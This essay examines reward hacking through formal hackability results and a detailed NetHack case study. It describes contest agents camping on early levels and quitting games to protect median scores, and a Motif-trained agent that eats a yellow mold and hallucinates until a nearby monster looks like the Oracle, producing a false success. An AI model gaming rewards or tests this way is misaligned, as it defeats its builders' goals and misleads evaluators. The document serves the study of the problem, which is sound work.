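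In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether a builder could ever find a proxy that is safe to maximise. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true value. A pair that is tied under either measure does not make the proxy hackable.

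Take three policies for the toy race, with invented true values:

| Policy | True value | Finishing only | Target and finish points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: finish the race | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| B: get halfway | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| C: circle in the loop | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The points rank C above A, so they are hackable. Scoring only whether the agent finishes treats B and C as equal, which loses information. But it never ranks the worse of two policies higher, so it is unhackable among these three.

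The proxy becomes hackable once the set of policies includes one that chooses at random at the start of each race, following A with a probability of 20 percent and C otherwise. This random policy has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 0.2. Policy B, which reliably gets halfway, has a true value of 4 and a proxy value of 0. The proxy therefore ranks the random policy above B, even though B has the higher true value.

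Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Restricting the agent to policies with nearly the best proxy score, or to policies that choose one action almost all the time, doesn't help. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves the whole ranking. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two policies on the list behave differently.

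The proof assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but not whether training would ever lead from the better policy to the worse one.

Because of that gap, one can reply that a rule only has to hold up under the optimisation it will actually face. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They call their definition arguably too strict, and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. Similarly, no learning algorithm would settle on the dice-rolling boat's strategy, because finishing every time scores higher on the proxy and is actually better.

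A hackable rule can be good enough, and nearly every rule in use has to be, but to rely on one the builder must know what optimisation it will face. Pan and colleagues' traffic controllers behaved well until their networks reached a certain size. The frozen reward models are a harder case, because the new agents weren't necessarily stronger than the old ones. The reward had worked before, but it failed when agents started again from scratch without anyone correcting it as they trained.

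A builder who relies on the reply should therefore record which agents trained under the repaired rule, in how many separate runs, for how long, and whether people were still adjusting the reward. Several good runs with a person watching are weak evidence that a run nobody watches will also go well.

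## A full worked case: the NetHack score

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, displayed in text characters. The program generates a new dungeon of about 50 levels for every game. To win, the hero must go down through the dungeon, find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back up and offer it to a god, which players call ascension. Ascension can take hundreds of thousands of turns, and if the hero dies, the player has to start again from the beginning.

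In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a test for learning agents. They would consider it solved once an agent wins ten games in a row with random characters. People have won 61 in a row, though perhaps not with random characters.

A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent never gets one, so a reward for winning alone would teach it nothing. Küttler and colleagues recommended comparing agents on the game's own score for the time being, calling it "a sensible proxy for incremental progress".

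### The price list

In the code of NetHack 3.6.6, the version they used, the running score is

score = 4E + B + G + 50(d − 1) + 1,000k

E is the experience points the hero has earned, mostly by killing monsters. B covers small bonuses, such as those for identifying a potion by drinking it. G is the gold the hero holds beyond the starting amount. The variable d is the deepest level reached, and k is how many of levels 21 to 30 the hero has reached.

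| Event | Points | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a newt, one of the weakest monsters | 4 | Yes, new monsters keep arriving |
| Killing a level-10 monster | 604 or more | Yes |
| Picking up a gold piece | 1 | Yes, but spending it loses the point |
| Identifying a kind of potion by drinking it | 10 | No |
| Reaching a new level, from 2 to 20 | 50 | No |
| Reaching a new level, from 21 to 30 | 1,050 | No |
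| Picking up the Amulet, or carrying it back up | 0 | |

Fighting earns many points. A monster's experience value grows roughly with the square of its level, with a flat bonus for any monster above level 8, so killing one level-10 monster adds as many points as reaching twelve new floors near the top of the dungeon. Unlike in OpenAI's rule for Dota 2, gold counts only while the hero holds it, so buying armour lowers the score. There is no penalty for taking more time.

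The most important omission from the running score is winning the game. NetHack doubles a winner's total at the end of the game if the hero stayed loyal to their original god, but an agent trained on changes in the running score gets no reward for winning.

### A proxy for beginners

The score is a reasonable proxy for progress while a player is weak and has to learn to fight and explore before winning is possible. It also separates most winners from most losers. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people.

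The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, which the formula gives a hero who reaches dungeon level 45 and earns no other points (50 × 44 + 10,000). Some experts try to win with a low score as an extra challenge. In an average winning game, depth accounts for well under 1 percent of the points, so the total depends far more on how much the player killed and collected.

A losing game can therefore outscore a winning one. In Hambro and colleagues' contest, the best program scored over 30,000 points in about 1 in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie (a strong type of fighter), but it didn't come close to winning any of those games. On points alone, they would rank above a win with 12,200.

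### What a median rewards

The contest ran for 144 days in 2021, as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Hambro and colleagues ranked the entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. This order put the goal of the game first, so a single win would have beaten any number of points. But no agent won, so every entry tied on zero wins and the median score decided the ranking.

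The winner, a hand-written program called AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300. The organisers describe that as only just above a beginner's score, though the limit they cite for beginners is 2,000. Hand-written programs took the first three places, and their best median was nearly three times that of the best neural entry.

Even that neural entry, RAPH, used hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing items, and its trained network took over only when a monster was near. The result therefore shows that hand-written rules helped a great deal, but it is not a clean comparison between programming and learning.

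The organisers changed the hero's role from game to game to encourage all-round agents. Some roles, such as Valkyrie and Samurai, are much stronger than others, such as Tourist and Healer. An invented example with five equally common roles shows what this does to a median, if each role always earns the same score:

| Strategy | Scores, from the weakest role to the strongest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
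| Play normally | 400; 800; 2,000; 9,000; 30,000 | 2,000 | 8,440 |
| Take the strongest role deeper | 400; 800; 2,000; 9,000; 90,000 | 2,000 | 20,440 |
| Keep weak roles on the upper levels | 1,500; 2,200; 2,600; 9,000; 30,000 | 2,600 | 9,060 |
| The same, and quit at 4,000 points | 1,500; 2,200; 2,600; 4,000; 4,000 | 2,600 | 2,860 |

Tripling the strongest role's score doesn't change the median, but keeping a Tourist out of danger can raise it. Once a game is safely above the median, more points don't help, and quitting saves time, which mattered because the evaluation had a time limit. In the development phase, an entry had two hours to play 512 games.

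Hambro and colleagues saw both strategies. RAPH and the second-best hand-written program showed signs of ending games early, with 46 and 44 percent of their games recorded as ending in "quit". AutoAscend's figure was 34 percent, so a high figure doesn't prove that a program quit to protect its median. RAPH and the third-ranked neural entry also seemed to keep their heroes on the first level. The organisers think that staying near the surface contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food.

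### Who found these strategies?

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in this contest "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there, but that word is misleading for much of the field. The three best programs used no neural network. RAPH's network controlled only the fighting, so a hand-written rule probably kept its hero on the first level. The organisers say that "many teams indulged" in strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress. Some of the purely neural entries may have learned to camp, but the contest report doesn't separate learned habits from built-in ones.

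Camping is a case of partial credit outweighing the goal, whether an agent learns it or a programmer writes it in. The fix depends on which of these happened. A better training reward might change a learned habit, but it wouldn't change a hand-written program whose makers had read the ranking rule. They knew that the aim of NetHack is to win, but they also knew that they couldn't win yet and that the median score would decide the prizes.

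Some evidence suggests that the ranking encouraged camping more than the score itself did. In a separate experiment, *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent on the score alone. Instead of camping, the agent hurried down the dungeon before it was strong enough to survive, collecting gold and the points for reaching new levels. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but changing only the score's formula might well have left the median's incentives in place.

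### An imaginary Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues were mainly testing a second source of reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of NetHack's short messages, such as "The door opens", and asked which message was the better sign of progress. They then trained a network to predict Llama 2's choices. The agent's reward for a message was the network's rating, reduced each time the message came up again in a game.

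An agent trained only on these ratings earned a higher game score than one trained on the score, so the retained share was more than 100 percent. Much of the game maker's system of point values still reached the agent indirectly. The researchers' standard instructions told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs", and the messages came from games played by an agent that was training on the score. When the researchers removed the hints from the instructions, the agent still played well but scored less.

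They also tried a task with a very rare reward, in which the agent earns 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of games, according to the 2023 paper. Dharna and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2024, give 40 percent. Either result would be remarkable, since no earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations.

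When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned this instead:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay beside it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait while the monster's appearance keeps changing, until it looks like the Oracle.

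The environment's program checked only whether a character next to the hero looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success, which was a false detection.

The last step takes luck as well as patience. Suppose a hallucination lasts 200 turns and a monster takes on one of 400 appearances at random each turn. The chance of seeing the Oracle at least once is then 1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, provided the hero survives. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

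An agent trained on the Oracle reward alone did not find the trick. It got no reward until the final step, and it was unlikely to live long enough to meet a yellow mold, eat it and then resist attacking the next monster. Training on Llama 2's ratings taught the agent to survive long enough to find the trick. The ratings may also have helped more directly, because the highest-rated messages included offers to eat a rothe's corpse and a sewer rat's. Klissarov and colleagues don't make this connection, but the trick requires eating a corpse, and these ratings rewarded the agent for standing over one.

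The paper calls the result "misalignment by composition", because neither reward led to the trick by itself. The trick also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When they were reworded with nearly the same meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. An evaluator who tested only that version would have found nothing wrong with the environment.

The researchers also tested the method on a patched version of the task, in which success didn't count while the hero was hallucinating. It still performed well, though with a lower success rate. The training method could therefore produce an agent that reached the Oracle, although the original figure was not evidence of this.

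### BALROG's measure of progress

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, replaced the game score in their benchmark for language models. They took a large set of games played by people and calculated, for each dungeon level, how likely a player who got that far was to win in the end. They did the same for experience levels, which rise as the hero earns experience points. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures:

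progress = max(p_D(d), p_X(x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, x is its highest experience level, and p_D and p_X are the two sets of human winning chances. The start of the game counts as 0 percent and a win as 100. The best model in 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.57 percent.

This clearly improves on the score in two ways. A win always gets full marks, however few points come with it. Each level also counts only once, so an agent that keeps killing newts eventually stops gaining credit.

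The measure still reflects value judgments. It counts only experience level and dungeon level as progress, so an agent gets no credit for useful equipment, or for carrying the Amulet back up until it wins. Dying doesn't lower the score. Because the formula uses only the higher of the two figures, an agent can entirely neglect either fighting or exploring.

The percentages also depend on who the players were. Among people, reaching level 10 is partly a sign of skill, because most who get there have prepared for it. An agent that falls through a series of holes to level 10 gets the same credit but is much less likely to win. So 5 percent progress does not mean an agent would win one game in twenty.

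With some invented winning chances, three agents might compare like this:

| Agent | From dungeon level | From experience level | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dives to level 10 and dies | 12% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Camps on level 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Explores and fights | 5% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The official rule ranks the all-round agent last. Scoring by the lower figure would rank it first, but would underrate an expert who gets deep into the dungeon with little fighting. Reporting both levels separately would avoid having to choose between the two rules.

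Camping does raise the score under the official rule, at least a little. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen-3.5-4B, in several ways. A version trained on the game's ordinary commands reached dungeon level 1.54 on average, while an untrained version that could call ready-made skills such as "explore" reached 2.45. The trained version still had the higher progress, 1.94 percent against 1.49, so it must have made up the difference through experience levels.

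### Do the two measures rank agents differently?

GPT-5 and Qwen-3.5-4B had the highest averages in Cupiał and colleagues' comparison. GPT-5 played without training on the game. Qwen-3.5-4B, a far smaller model, was trained first to imitate another model's games and then on changes in the score. Both used a library of 78 skills that the researchers wrote by hand.

| Agent | Score | Progress | Dungeon level |
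|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,279 ± 152 | 4.64% ± 0.38 | 5.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained | 1,016 ± 93 | 5.25% ± 0.49 | 5.86 |

GPT-5 leads on score and Qwen leads on progress. But the gap in score is about one and a half standard errors of the difference and the gap in progress is about one, so the reversal could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so these may not be the best results to date.

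Score and progress rank the 14 models that used the skills without training in the same order, except for two pairs of adjacent models. Training on the score also raised both measures. After Qwen learned from the other model's games, its score rose from 626 to 1,016 and its progress from 3.41 to 5.25 percent. For agents still struggling with the first few levels, the score remains a sensible proxy, as Küttler and colleagues thought.

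The skill library made more difference here than the choice of measure. Without it, using only the ordinary commands, GPT-5 scored 233 points instead of 1,279, and its progress fell to 1.78 percent. Anyone who cites the higher figures as evidence of what GPT-5 can do should also mention that it used skills written by people.

None of these scores comes near AutoAscend's 2021 median of 5,300. The conditions mostly favoured the language models, which always played a Valkyrie, while AutoAscend had to play every role. But Cupiał and colleagues stopped each game after 5,000 steps, which limited how many points a model could collect.

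The two measures may agree less closely as agents improve. These agents are all at a stage of the game where killing monsters, gaining levels and going deeper tend to happen together. Later in the game, a player can win with 12,200 points or lose with 30,000, and the two measures would rank those games in opposite orders.
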